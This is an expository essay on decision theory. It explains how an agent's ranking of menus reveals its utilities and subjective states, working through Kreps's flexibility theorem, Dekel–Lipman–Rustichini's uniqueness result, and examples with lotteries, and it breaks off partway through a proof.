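# Identifying an agent's utility and subjective states from its choices between menus

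## What a choice between menus can reveal

In decision theory, a menu is a nonempty set of options from which an agent will later choose one. Agents often rank menus before choosing from them, as when they book one restaurant rather than another, pay extra for a refundable ticket, or sign a contract that leaves some decision open. Such a ranking is evidence of what the agent expects to want, since somebody who pays to keep an option open presumably sees some chance of using it. Since the late 1970s, economists have worked out which future wants an observer can infer from these rankings, how much each want counts, and when quite different descriptions of the agent fit exactly the same choices.

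The restaurant is the standard example. It goes back to the economist David Kreps, whose 1979 paper on preference for flexibility is the starting point for most later work. In the version in Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the agent commits today to a menu for a dinner several months away, then orders one dish from it on the night. The agent's ranking of menus at the first stage is its menu preference. A ranking of single dishes that may govern the order on the night is a later preference (the literature says "ex post preference"). The observer sees only the first stage, the choice of menu, and has to infer everything about the second.

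### An agent that knows what it will want

Suppose the agent knows exactly how it will rank the dishes on the night. Then only the best item on a menu matters, because the agent will order that one and leave the rest. If u(b) is the utility of dish b, the value of menu x is

V(x) = max u(b), taken over all b in x.

The best dish on a combined menu is the better of the two original menus' best dishes. So if an agent values a menu by its best dish, and menu x is at least as good as menu y, then x is exactly as good as the union of x and y.

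The converse also holds, at least for a finite list of dishes. Suppose a ranking of menus is complete (it compares every pair), is transitive (it has no cycles) and obeys this rule. If {steak} is the agent's favourite one-dish menu, it is at least as good as {chicken}, so by the rule it is exactly as good as {steak, chicken}. That pair is then at least as good as {fish}, so it is exactly as good as all three dishes together. The same steps show that any other menu is exactly as good as its best dish alone. An agent that obeys the rule therefore behaves exactly like one with a single, known later preference.

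Now suppose the agent strictly prefers {steak, chicken} to {steak} and to {chicken}. The rule makes the pair only as good as the better of the two single-dish menus, so no single later preference can produce this ranking. This is why Kreps took a desire for flexibility as the sign of uncertainty about later tastes.

An agent with only two possible later preferences can value a menu of two dishes more than either dish alone. Suppose an agent puts weight 0.9 on an evening when steak is worth 10 and chicken 4, and weight 0.1 on an evening when steak is worth 2 and chicken 8. Then {steak} is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and {chicken} is worth 4.4. The pair is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, because the agent can order whichever dish it prefers that evening. Adding chicken to {steak} therefore raises the menu's value by 0.6, even though the agent will probably order steak.

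Indifference to an extra dish is also informative. If the agent is indifferent between a menu and the same menu with fish added, it must see no circumstance in which fish would beat everything already there, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) point out in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*. With enough of these comparisons, an observer can start to work out which later preferences the agent considers possible.

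"Uncertainty about tastes" has to be read loosely here. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on menu preferences, gives a second reason to value flexibility: the agent may expect to learn some fact about the world before it chooses. A diner whose tastes never change may still want both fish and steak on the menu, so as to choose after finding out whether the fish is fresh. In both cases the diner could rank either dish higher on the night, and a ranking of plain menus shows only that this is possible.

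The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. A dieter may prefer a menu with only a healthy dish to one that also includes a fattening dish. Kreps excluded such cases by assuming monotonicity, which means a menu is never worse than any of its subsets.

### Lotteries and the units of utility

The steak example depended on the numbers 10, 4, 2 and 8, which a ranking of dishes alone does not supply. Any numbers that keep the dishes in the right order represent that ranking equally well, so their averages mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four items in the same order, but the second gamble then averages 5 and looks better.

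The solution, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, is to have the agent rank lotteries. A lottery is a known probability distribution over a finite set of prizes. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they like the lottery exactly as much as Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one.

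This procedure assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that some utility function on the prizes reproduces a ranking of lotteries in this way if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.

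That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Replacing u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, changes every expected utility to a times its old value plus b, so the lotteries keep the same order. Any other transformation of u would change the order of some lotteries.

Many people violate independence. In a version of the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the sure money. If the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options pay nothing instead, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. No utility function yields both choices. The sharpest results about menus assume that later preferences follow expected utility, so the paradox is a problem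 for them too, at least as descriptions of people.

Because a and b can be chosen freely, utility has no natural zero or unit. Two travellers can rank every lottery over the three cities the same way, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that their rankings give no basis for comparing the strength of their preferences. The same difficulty arises for a single agent with two possible later preferences. The agent may prefer chicken one evening and steak another, but it is unclear how to compare the strengths of those two preferences.

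### What it means to identify a state

A representation is a formula, with its states, utilities and weights, that ranks menus exactly as the agent does. The steak example used this one:

V(x) = Σ w(s) · max u(b, s), with the sum over all s and each maximum over all b in x.

Each s is a subjective state, meaning one possible later preference. The observer infers these states from the agent's choices rather than supplying them in advance. The subjective state space is the set of all these states. The aggregator is the rule that turns the best attainable utility in each state into one value for the menu. Here it is a weighted sum, but other agents might need a different rule. For example, a very cautious agent might judge a menu by its best attainable utility in the worst state, which replaces the sum with a minimum.

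Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not to) Do Decision Theory*, distinguish representation theorems, which establish what behaviour goes with a given formula, from identification theorems, which establish how much of the formula the behaviour pins down. Part of a representation is identified if it is the same in every representation of the given form, apart from stated changes of scale or labels. Bangkok's position three quarters of the way up the scale is identified, but its utility of 4 is not, because rescaling can change that number. The 1998 survey by Dekel and colleagues gives a similar example for money. Calling someone's utility function concave means that the person is averse to risk, but saying that its slope at $100 is below 10 tells us nothing about the person, since a change of units can reverse it.

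The words "of the given form" matter in that definition because an observer can always make a quantity unique by fixing it by convention. Kreps's formula has no weights. It adds up the best utilities across states, which is the same as giving every state equal weight. This doesn't show that the agent finds all its possible later tastes equally likely. Dekel and Lipman make the general point that the equality of probabilities has no meaning if the modeller had to set them equal.

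An observer of the diner would have to identify the states, their weights, and the scale on which utility in one state compares with utility in another. The states are the diner's possible later preferences, and a quite different set might explain the menu preference just as well. Kreps proved that for menus of ordinary, riskless options, suitable states exist but are not unique. One would like to read the weights, such as the 0.1 on the chicken evening, as the agent's own probabilities, but they are hard to separate from the scale. Chicken added 0.6 to the value of the menu because 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, where 6 is the advantage of chicken over steak on that evening, but 0.2 × 3 would have given the same value. How much the theorems on menu choice can identify depends heavily on what the menus contain and on what the observer assumes about the agent.

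### Acting "as if"

Even a perfectly identified state need not be anything the agent has in mind. Kreps's assumptions concern only the ranking of menus, so they don't require the agent to recognise the states, which appear only in the resulting formula. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent that ranks menus drawn from three items purely by length, preferring longer ones. This agent satisfies Kreps's assumptions, so it has a representation with several subjective states and a favourite item in each, although it may simply like long menus.

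In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they had definite probabilities in mind and maximised expected utility. This is a sensible idea, since a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails probably thinks heads more likely. But Savage's theorem does not establish that people carry out the calculation, and few economists think they do. Dekel and Lipman consider a model's story about how people decide useful because a plausible story gives some reason to trust the model's predictions in new situations. The predictions concern only choices, so an implausible story cannot refute them.

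They imagine that a psychologist could measure utilities and found that a person values consumption in one state three times as much as in another. They write that they would still use the equivalent model in which utility is the same in both states and the probabilities differ, because it is easier to work with. That is reasonable for predicting who buys insurance. It is much less satisfying for anyone who wants to know what the agent expects, since by their own account the convenient model can differ from the true one even when both imply the same choices.

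*Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) reinterpreted the same mathematics in a way that made it harder to ignore the question of what the agent has in mind. An unforeseen contingency is a possibility that the agent does not think of when it decides, as opposed to one it has considered and given probability zero. One sign of the difference, according to the 1998 survey by Dekel and colleagues, is that the empty remark "this might or might not happen" can change the agent's decision. Savage's framework cannot represent unforeseen contingencies, because it starts from a complete list of the states of the world. Kreps proposed looking instead at how much flexibility the agent "wishes to preserve in the future". A person who knows that their list is incomplete will be reluctant to commit now to every later action, and will give something up to stay flexible.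 Tjalling Koopmans had discussed a similar model in 1964, partly for the same reason.

This reading is awkward because the representation gives the agent a complete and coherent list of everything it might come to want, and an agent with such a list does not seem to have overlooked much. Dekel and colleagues, whose paper takes unforeseen contingencies as its main motivation, raise this objection themselves and write that they "remain agnostic on this point". The menu preference would be the same whether the agent replaces events it cannot imagine with feelings it can and reasons about those, or the list belongs only to the modeller and the agent has just a vague sense that it should keep its options open.

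For contracts, it matters whether people know every way their utilities might turn out or only act as if they do. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that if all the parties know these possibilities, and know that the others know them, then it does not matter that they cannot foresee the physical events. Their argument relies on a mechanism that seems to need parties who actually have this knowledge, so it does not obviously apply to people who only act as if they have it. To test for unforeseen states from behaviour, an observer needs a record of what the agent later picks from the menu, as well as the choice between menus.

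## Menus of certain options: states exist but are not unique

Kreps's 1979 theorem covers menus whose options are certain, so the diner gets exactly the dish they order. The diner ranks every menu that can be made from a finite list of dishes. The theorem shows which of these rankings could come from a diner who is unsure of their later tastes, and its proof constructs a set of subjective states for each such ranking.

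### Kreps's assumptions

Kreps assumed that the ranking is complete, transitive and monotonic. His last assumption, which later papers call ordinal submodularity, is that if adding some options to a menu does not improve it, adding them after the menu has grown does not improve it either. Formally, if x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z for every menu z, where ~ denotes indifference and ∪ combines menus.

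For example, a diner who sees no use for fish on a menu with steak and chicken must also see no use for it once pasta is on the menu. Fish was useless because, whatever the diner turned out to want, either steak or chicken would be at least as good, and both are still on the longer menu. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, state the equivalent condition that an option that adds value to a large menu must add value to every smaller menu inside it. They argue that this condition makes sense even for someone who values variety for its own sake, since any variety in the small menu is also in the large one.

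Ordinal submodularity can fail when a menu gives information about its options. Suppose a diner trusts the fish only at restaurants that also serve oysters. Adding fish to {steak} has no value for this diner, but adding it to {steak, oysters} does. This violates ordinal submodularity, although monotonicity holds because the diner never dislikes a longer menu.

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus satisfies all these assumptions if and only if there is a finite set of states S, and a utility U(b, s) for each option b in each state s, such that

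V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), with the sum over all s in S and each maximum over all b in x,

ranks menus exactly as the agent does. The sum itself has no content here, because Kreps showed that allowing any other strictly increasing rule would not let in a single new ranking.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose the formula holds and y is worthless to x. Adding y to x cannot lower the best utility in any state, and it leaves the total unchanged, so it leaves the best utility unchanged in every state. This means that in every state x already contains an option at least as good as everything in y. That remains true after the agent adds z to x, so y is worthless to the larger menu too.

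### How the ranking yields states

The proof of the other direction constructs the states from the ranking alone. Say that menu x dominates menu y if adding y to x is worthless, meaning x ~ x ∪ y. Let f(x) be the set of all options that x dominates, including the options in x itself.

The menu x also dominates f(x) as a whole. If fish and pasta are each worthless additions to x, ordinal submodularity implies that fish is still worthless once pasta is on the menu, so adding both is worthless. Repeating this for every option in f(x) gives x ~ f(x), so f(x) is the largest set that x dominates. Applying f a second time adds nothing, because any option that is a worthless addition to f(x) is, by monotonicity, also a worthless addition to x and therefore already in f(x).

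A set is closed if f(x) = x, meaning that adding any option outside it would improve it. A function like f is called a closure operator. In *Closure and preferences*, Chambers, Miller and Yenmez (2020) showed that Kreps's condition is closely tied to the existence of such an operator, even for an agent that cannot compare every pair of menus.

The earlier diner will probably want steak (weight 0.9), in which case steak is worth 10 and chicken 4, but may want chicken (weight 0.1), in which case chicken is worth 8 and steak 2. Suppose fish is also available, worth 5 on the likely evening and 3 on the unlikely one. An observer who knows none of these numbers can construct the values in the last column of the table from the ranking.

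| Menu x | Value to the diner | f(x) | Constructed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 9.8 | all three | 9 |
| {steak, chicken} | 9.8 | all three | 9 |
| {steak, fish} | 9.3 | {steak, fish} | 8 |
| {steak} | 9.2 | {steak} | 7 |
| {chicken, fish} | 5.3 | {chicken, fish} | 6 |
| {fish} | 4.8 | {fish} | 4 |
| {chicken} | 4.4 | {chicken} | 3 |

The construction has one state for each closed set s. In that state, every option inside s has utility 0 and every option outside s has the same positive utility, w(s). The state for {steak, fish}, for instance, is an evening when the agent wants only chicken. A menu's utility in state s is therefore w(s) if it contains any option outside s, and 0 otherwise. In the state for the full list of dishes, every option has utility 0, so we can ignore that state.

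Menu x dominates menu y exactly when y does no better than x in any of these states. Suppose first that y does no better than x in any state. In the state for f(x), x yields zero utility, so y must too. Then y is in f(x), which means that x dominates y. Conversely, suppose x dominates y. Any closed set that contains x also contains everything x dominates, including y, so y yields zero utility in every state where x does.

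It remains to choose the utilities w(s) so that the totals follow the agent's ranking. A menu's total falls short of the full menu's total by the sum of w(s) over the closed sets that contain it. We can work down the ranking from the top. When we reach a closed set x, any larger closed set containing it ranks strictly higher, since otherwise x would dominate it. The utilities for those larger sets are therefore already in place, and only w(x) is new. If we make the shortfall at each rank large enough, and the same for all menus of that rank, w(x) always comes out positive. This completes the proof. (Modica (2002), in *A note on preference for flexibility*, offers an easier route to Kreps's result and extends it to three periods, where the agent first chooses among sets of menus.)

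For the diner, one choice that works is w = 1 for the closed sets {steak}, {fish} and {steak, fish}, and w = 3 for {chicken} and {chicken, fish}. The menu {steak} then scores 3 in the state for {chicken}, 1 in the state for {fish} and 3 in the state for {chicken, fish}, for a total of 7. The totals put all seven menus in the right order.

But the five constructed states differ from the diner's two possible tastes. Each taste ranks the three dishes at three different levels, while each constructed state has only two levels, good and bad. The 0.9 and 0.1 do not appear in the states either. Two-level preferences appear because they are the smallest pieces available. Nehring and Puppe, who call them dichotomous, show that the domination relation of any agent satisfying Kreps's conditions is a combination of them. Their result uses only comparisons between a menu and a larger menu that contains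 it. Comparisons such as {steak} against {chicken, fish} affect the sizes of the utilities but are not used to find the closed sets.

### Which other states would do

Dekel and colleagues say that Kreps's Theorem 2 characterises which changes to a state space preserve the menu ranking, but they know of no simple or useful way to state those changes.

There is a more convenient test for the looser form of the representation, where any strictly increasing rule may replace the sum. It follows from a theorem on closure operators by Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*. A list of later preferences works if and only if it meets two conditions:

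- For every preference on the list and every option b, the set of options no better than b is closed.
- For every closed set and every option outside it, some preference on the list places that option above everything in the set.

The closed-set condition determines which tastes an observer can rule out. A taste that ranks fish above both steak and chicken fails the condition, because the set of dishes below fish would be {steak, chicken}, which isn't closed. The observer can therefore be sure that no such state occurs. A taste for steak first, chicken second and fish last passes, because {fish} and {chicken, fish} are both closed. The diner never has this taste, but an observer could add it to the diner's two real tastes, with a small enough weight, without changing the ranking of menus.

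Every representation of a menu ranking must agree on which options are, in some state, strictly better than everything on a given menu, because those are exactly the options that improve the menu. The agent's choices also show when one option is at least as good as another in every state, because adding the second to a menu that has only the first then doesn't improve it. But the choices usually don't determine how these individual comparisons combine into complete rankings of the options.

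One natural response is to look for the fewest states that will do, and Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to find that number. They discard any closed set that is the overlap of other closed sets, then find the largest group of remaining sets in which no set contains another. The size of that group is the number of states needed. For the diner, they would discard {fish}, because it is the overlap of {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish}. Among any three of the remaining sets, one contains another, so two states are enough.

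In this case the two states must be the diner's real tastes. Steak must rank first in one state and chicken in the other. Fish must rank above chicken in some state, which can only be the one where steak is first, and above steak in some state, which can only be the one where chicken is first. So the rankings are steak, fish, chicken in one state and chicken, fish, steak in the other. This argument does not work in general.

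### An agent that prefers longer menus

The earlier agent that ranks menus purely by their number of options has three options, b1, b2 and b3. Its ranking is a natural benchmark for flexibility. Monotonicity alone leaves many pairs of menus uncompared. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) proves that, among complete rankings, ranking by number of options implies the choices closest overall to those based on monotonicity alone.

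Any representation of this agent needs at least three states. Removing b1 from the full menu makes the menu worse, so there must be a state in which b1 is strictly the best option, and the same is true of b2 and b3. Here are two representations, A and B, that each use exactly three states.

| Option | A: state 1 | A: state 2 | A: state 3 | B: state 1 | B: state 2 | B: state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
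| b1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| b3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under A, a menu's value is the number of options it contains. Under B, any single option is worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The pair {b1, b2} is worth 3 in state 1, 3 in state 2 and 2 in state 3, for a total of 8, and the other pairs also total 8. The full menu is worth 3 in every state, for a total of 9. Both representations rank menus by their number of options, so both fit the agent perfectly.

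A and B have no later preference in common. Under A, the agent always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two options. Under B, it always has one of three strict rankings: b1 over b2 over b3, b2 over b3 over b1, or b3 over b1 over b2.

We can even swap the agent's second and third choices in every state of B. The resulting representation, C, gives the three options utilities (3, 1, 2) in one state, (2, 3, 1) in another and (1, 2, 3) in the last. Single options are again worth 6, pairs 8 and the full menu 9. If the agent's favourite is b1 and the kitchen has run out of it, the agent orders b2 under B and b3 under C. An observer therefore can't infer the agent's second choice from even a complete ranking of menus.

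For this agent, adding any missing option improves a menu, so every set of options is closed. Every possible ranking of the three options therefore satisfies the closed-set condition, and the observer cannot rule out any of them as a later preference.

Dekel and colleagues, who use this agent to motivate their own theorem, point out that two such state spaces can be combined into another representation. Combining A and B gives six states, with menus worth 7, 10 and 12. The same choices are therefore compatible with three states or with six, so an economist cannot measure how uncertain this agent is about the future by counting its states. Dekel and colleagues see further trouble for models with several agents, which need to describe what the agents believe about one another's possible tastes. This is hard to do without a definite list of tastes. They also doubt that an observer could find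 an agent's probabilities for its states without first identifying the states.

### Bets with menus as prizes

Part of the problem is that a ranking of menus by length doesn't distinguish the values 1, 2, 3 from the values 6, 8, 9. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) deals with this by having the agent rank bets whose prizes are menus. Such a bet, which Savage called an act, assigns a prize to each possible outcome of some outside matter, such as tomorrow's weather. If the agent's ranking of these bets satisfies Savage's axioms, the agent ranks them by the expected value of the menu won. The values of the menus are then fixed up to a positive affine transformation, as the utilities of the holidays were.

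We can offer the agent a choice between any pair of options for certain and a bet on a coin it thinks is fair, which gives the full menu on heads and a single option on tails. With the values in A, the bet is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the pair, so the agent is indifferent. With the values in B, the bet is worth (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 and the pair is worth 8, so the agent takes the pair.

As Dekel and colleagues describe it, Nehring then allows only later preferences with two levels of utility, and obtains a unique representation among those. A calculation like the one in Kreps's proof shows why this works. Suppose menus of one, two and three options are worth 6, 8 and 9. A pair is worth 1 less than the full menu, so the state in which only the third option is good must have utility 1. A single option is worth 3 less than the full menu. Two states of that kind account for 2 of this, so the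 state in which both other options are good must also have utility 1. Each menu in turn adds one unknown, which the menu's value determines. This gives three states in which a single option is good and three in which a single option is bad. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the same calculation gives a utility of 0 to the states in which two options are good, which leaves only the states of A.

The calculation by itself could produce negative utilities. Nehring's main axiom, indirect stochastic dominance, rules these out. It expresses what the paper calls a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". Suppose tastes have two levels and, whichever set of dishes the agent turns out to want, a first bet is at least as likely as a second to win a menu containing a wanted dish. Then the agent must not prefer the second bet.

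Nehring's theorem is an advance because bets reveal differences in value that a plain ranking of menus hides. But the uniqueness also depends on the restriction to two levels, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know the agent's actual tastes. B and C give every menu the same value, so no bet on menus can separate them. They also yield the same six states when cut into two-level pieces. For example, the utilities (3, 2, 1) equal 1 for every option, plus 1 for b1 and b2, plus 1 for b1 alone. B and C differ only in which pieces occur together on the same evening, and the two-level representation discards this information. The representation can also be larger than necessary. It uses six states here when three would be enough, and Dekel and colleagues note that it is typically not the smallest available. Menus of lotteries can separate A from B without this restriction, because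 the later preferences then have to rank mixtures of the options as well as the options themselves.

### When the observer gives up Kreps's conditions

Kreps's conditions exclude many rankings. Three options make seven menus, which can be ranked without ties in 5,040 ways. Only 48 of these rankings satisfy monotonicity. All 48 also satisfy ordinal submodularity, because adding a new option to a menu always improves it when there are no ties. So if Kreps's model is wrong, an observer who asks an agent to rank seven menus has a good chance of finding that out.

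That changes once the model allows some states to count against a menu. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxed both monotonicity and ordinal submodularity and still obtained an additive representation. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, who prove a similar result by way of closure operators, write it as

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s) over the positive states − Σ max U(b, s) over the negative states.

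In a negative state, the agent choosing the menu would prefer its later self to do badly. An example is a dieter who expects to want cake and wishes they wouldn't. Every ranking of menus from a finite list can be represented in this form, including all 5,040 rankings above and any random ranking. According to Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, n options never require more than 2(2ⁿ − 1) states, which is 14 for three options.

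We can assign the menus any numbers that follow the agent's ranking and work down from the full menu, as before. Each menu adds one new unknown, so a solution always exists. Kreps's conditions were needed only to keep the utilities positive.

The resulting states can be misleading, as they are for the diner who trusts the fish only where there are oysters. Suppose the diner values {steak}, {steak, fish} and {steak, oysters} at 5, the full menu at 6, {fish, oysters} at 3, and {fish} and {oysters} at 1 each. Working down from the full menu gives a utility of −1 to the state in which fish and oysters are good and steak is bad. The diner has nothing against seafood and takes oysters as a sign that the fish is good, but the negative utility, read literally, means that the diner expects evenings of wanting seafood and disapproves of them in advance. Other numbers that rank the menus the same way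 would also give this state a negative utility, because in a representation with two-level states its utility always equals minus the amount that fish adds to {steak, oysters}.

Even the sign of a state can depend on the representation. Dekel and colleagues construct a ranking of menus with two additive representations that share a later preference, which must count positively in one and negatively in the other. An observer who saw only choices between menus of certain options could not tell whether the agent welcomes this preference or wants protection from it.

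Gorno was mainly interested in Dekel and colleagues' model of menus of lotteries, which assumes expected utility in every later state. In its general form, with positive and negative states, the model does not restrict how agents rank menus of certain options. In an earlier version of the result, a working paper with the same title, Gorno (2010) shows that any ranking of menus of certain options can be extended to a ranking of menus of lotteries that satisfies the model's continuity and linearity conditions.

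Gorno adds that this may no longer hold once the observer imposes further axioms, and the oyster diner is an example. This diner never prefers a shorter menu, but suppose we also require monotonicity for menus of lotteries. Every state in the additive model must then count positively, and the easy half of Kreps's proof shows that ordinal submodularity follows. The diner's ranking of ordinary menus violates ordinal submodularity, which proves that this stricter model is wrong about the diner. No ranking of ordinary menus could refute the general model, so an observer who wants to test it has to offer menus that include lotteries.

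## Menus of lotteries: how the states become unique

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, had the agent rank menus of options with certain outcomes, and quite different sets of states could explain the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues (2001) replaced these options with lotteries over a finite set of prizes and required every preference the agent might later have over the lotteries to follow expected utility. With both changes, the agent's complete ranking of menus determines its subjective states.

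Diners don't order lotteries such as an even chance of steak or fish, and Dekel and colleagues admit that menus of lotteries are artificial for food. But they point out that diners care about the taste and texture of a dish, and any order is a lottery over those. That is fair, although a real diner has only a rough idea of the odds, while the theory assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that the observer can set them at will.

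### Later preferences as directions

With three prizes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one of the prizes b1, b2 and b3 with certainty. The midpoint of the side between b1 and b3 gives those two prizes a chance of one half each, and the centre gives all three a chance of one third each. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the straight line between them.

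An expected-utility preference has straight, parallel indifference lines in this triangle. The lines are straight because any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. They are parallel because shifting a given amount of probability from one prize to another changes expected utility by the same amount, whatever the starting lottery. So one arrow, at right angles to the lines and pointing towards better lotteries, describes the entire preference. Only the arrow's direction matters, since rescaling the utilities doesn't change the ranking. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, each possible later preference over three prizes is therefore a direction on a circle.

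We can give each preference a single arrow by requiring the three utilities to add up to zero and their squares to add up to one. For example, the utilities (3, 2, 1) become roughly (0.71, 0, −0.71). Dekel and colleagues made the absolute values add up to one in their 2001 paper, but switched to squares in a 2007 correction so that distances between menus would match differences in the utilities they offer.

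The agent that ranks menus of non-random options by the number of options they contain had three competing representations. Under A, it has only a favourite in each state. Under B and C, it also has a second choice in each state, but B and C assign different ones. When the states are drawn as arrows, A's arrows point straight at the three corners, 120 degrees apart. Turning each of them 30 degrees towards the next corner gives B, and turning them 30 degrees the other way gives C.

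The observer can detect this turn by including lotteries in the menus, but not from any ranking of menus made from the corners alone. Suppose the utilities in A, B and C are now expected-utility numbers, and a menu contains b1 and a lottery with an even chance of b2 or b3. The table shows this menu's value under each representation, before and after the observer adds one more lottery.

| Menu | A | B | C |
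|---|---|---|---|
| b1, and an even chance of b2 or b3 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The same, plus an even chance of b1 or b3 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| The same, plus an even chance of b1 or b2 | 2 | 7.5 | 8 |

The 8 under B comes from the state in which the agent's utilities are 3 for b3, 2 for b1 and 1 for b2. In that state, both lotteries on the original menu are worth 2, and the added lottery, an even chance of b1 or b3, is worth 2.5. The added lottery is not strictly best in any other state of B, or in any state of A or C.

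An agent described by A doesn't care about either addition, one described by B wants only the chance of b1 or b3, and one described by C wants only the chance of b1 or b2. Two questions are therefore enough to separate the three representations, including B and C, which could not be told apart even with bets on menus of riskless options. The observer has to ask these questions because the agent's ranking of the riskless menus doesn't predict its answers.

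An agent that simply likes long menus would want both additions, and so would an agent with all six states of B and C. We can tell them apart by offering to add a lottery, with equal chances of b1 and b2, to the menu {b1, b2}. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of b1 and b2, so it can't be better than both in any state. An agent that still wants the lottery added must have some reason other than satisfying a later expected-utility preference.

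### What Dekel and colleagues assume

The last question tests the main assumption of the 2001 paper, indifference to randomisation. The paper's basic formula, which the authors call a weak expected-utility representation, is

V(x) = u(best utility from x in state 1, best utility from x in state 2, …).

Each state has a different expected-utility preference. The aggregator u can be almost any rule, as long as V is continuous. It can add up the states' best utilities, take the smallest of them, or fall when one of them rises, as it might for a dieter who expects to crave cake.

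We could pad any representation with states that don't affect u, so Dekel and colleagues require every state to be relevant. When there are finitely many states, a state is relevant if the agent strictly prefers one menu to another even though both offer the same best utility in every other state. A state of total indifference is never relevant, because every menu offers the same utility in it. If u takes the minimum, a state is relevant if it determines the minimum in some such comparison.

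A menu preference has a representation of this kind if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **Weak order.** The ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Continuity.** A strict preference between two menus survives any small enough change to either menu. Two menus are within a distance ε of each other if every lottery on one has a lottery within ε of it on the other.
- **Nontriviality.** The agent is not indifferent between all menus.
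- **Indifference to randomisation.** A menu is exactly as good as the menu that also contains every mixture of its lotteries.

This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1, and the rest is about uniqueness. If the agent has a representation with finitely many states, every other representation of this kind has exactly the same states. If there are infinitely many states, they are unique up to closure, meaning that two representations can differ only over states that other states approach arbitrarily closely.

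The theorem doesn't assume monotonicity, so it covers agents that sometimes prefer a shorter menu. Dekel and colleagues regard indifference to randomisation as a weak requirement, both for a rational agent and as a description of people. But it excludes some people, such as a diner who can't choose between steak and fish and values being able to let a coin decide. They also mention agents that dislike large menus because they are hard to think through. If that burden grows with the number of options, adding all the mixtures makes the menu worse, and the theorem doesn't apply.

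The agent that counts options satisfied Kreps's assumptions, but it fails two of the conditions. It values mixtures that no expected-utility maximiser could use. It also violates continuity, because it sees a large difference between b1 alone and a menu of b1 and a lottery that gives b1 99.99% of the time. With lotteries, we can therefore tell that its liking for long menus does not come from expected-utility preferences it might have later.

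### Turning a menu into a function

Given continuity and indifference to randomisation, adding all mixtures and boundary points to a menu doesn't change its value. So we can consider only menus that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they include the straight line between any two of their lotteries). In the triangle, such a menu is a point, a line segment or a solid shape without dents.

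Take an arrow s and a line at right angles to it. Slide the line across the menu in the direction of s and stop just before it leaves the menu. The lotteries it touches there are the ones that an agent with later preference s would choose. Their utility is

σ(s) = max [β(b1)s₁ + β(b2)s₂ + β(b3)s₃], taken over all lotteries β in x.

Here β(b1) is the probability of b1, and s₁ is the utility of b1 in state s. The menu's support function, σ, gives the best utility for every direction. If the menu contains only the centre of the triangle, σ is 0 everywhere, because the utilities add up to zero. If the menu is a disc of radius r around the centre, σ is r everywhere.

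The menu can be recovered from σ by drawing the line for each direction at the distance σ gives and keeping only the lotteries on the near side of every line. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) list the properties that make these functions useful in *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"*. Each closed, convex menu has its own support function. If one menu contains another, its support function is at least as high in every direction. Mixing two menus mixes their support functions in the same proportion, and the distance between two menus is the largest gap between their support functions.

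This explains how so few conditions can produce a set of states. Weak order and continuity ensure that some continuous function V ranks the menus as the agent does. Since the support function determines the menu, V depends only on the best utility the menu offers in each direction. This already gives the formula, with every direction on the circle as a state.

Most of these states may be irrelevant. Dekel and colleagues keep a direction only if, for every arc around it, however small, the agent prefers one menu to another even though their support functions differ only inside that arc. They then have to show that the remaining directions are enough. Suppose they were not. Then some menu x inside a larger menu x′ would offer the same best utility as x′ in every direction kept, yet the agent would not be indifferent between them. Say it prefers x′.

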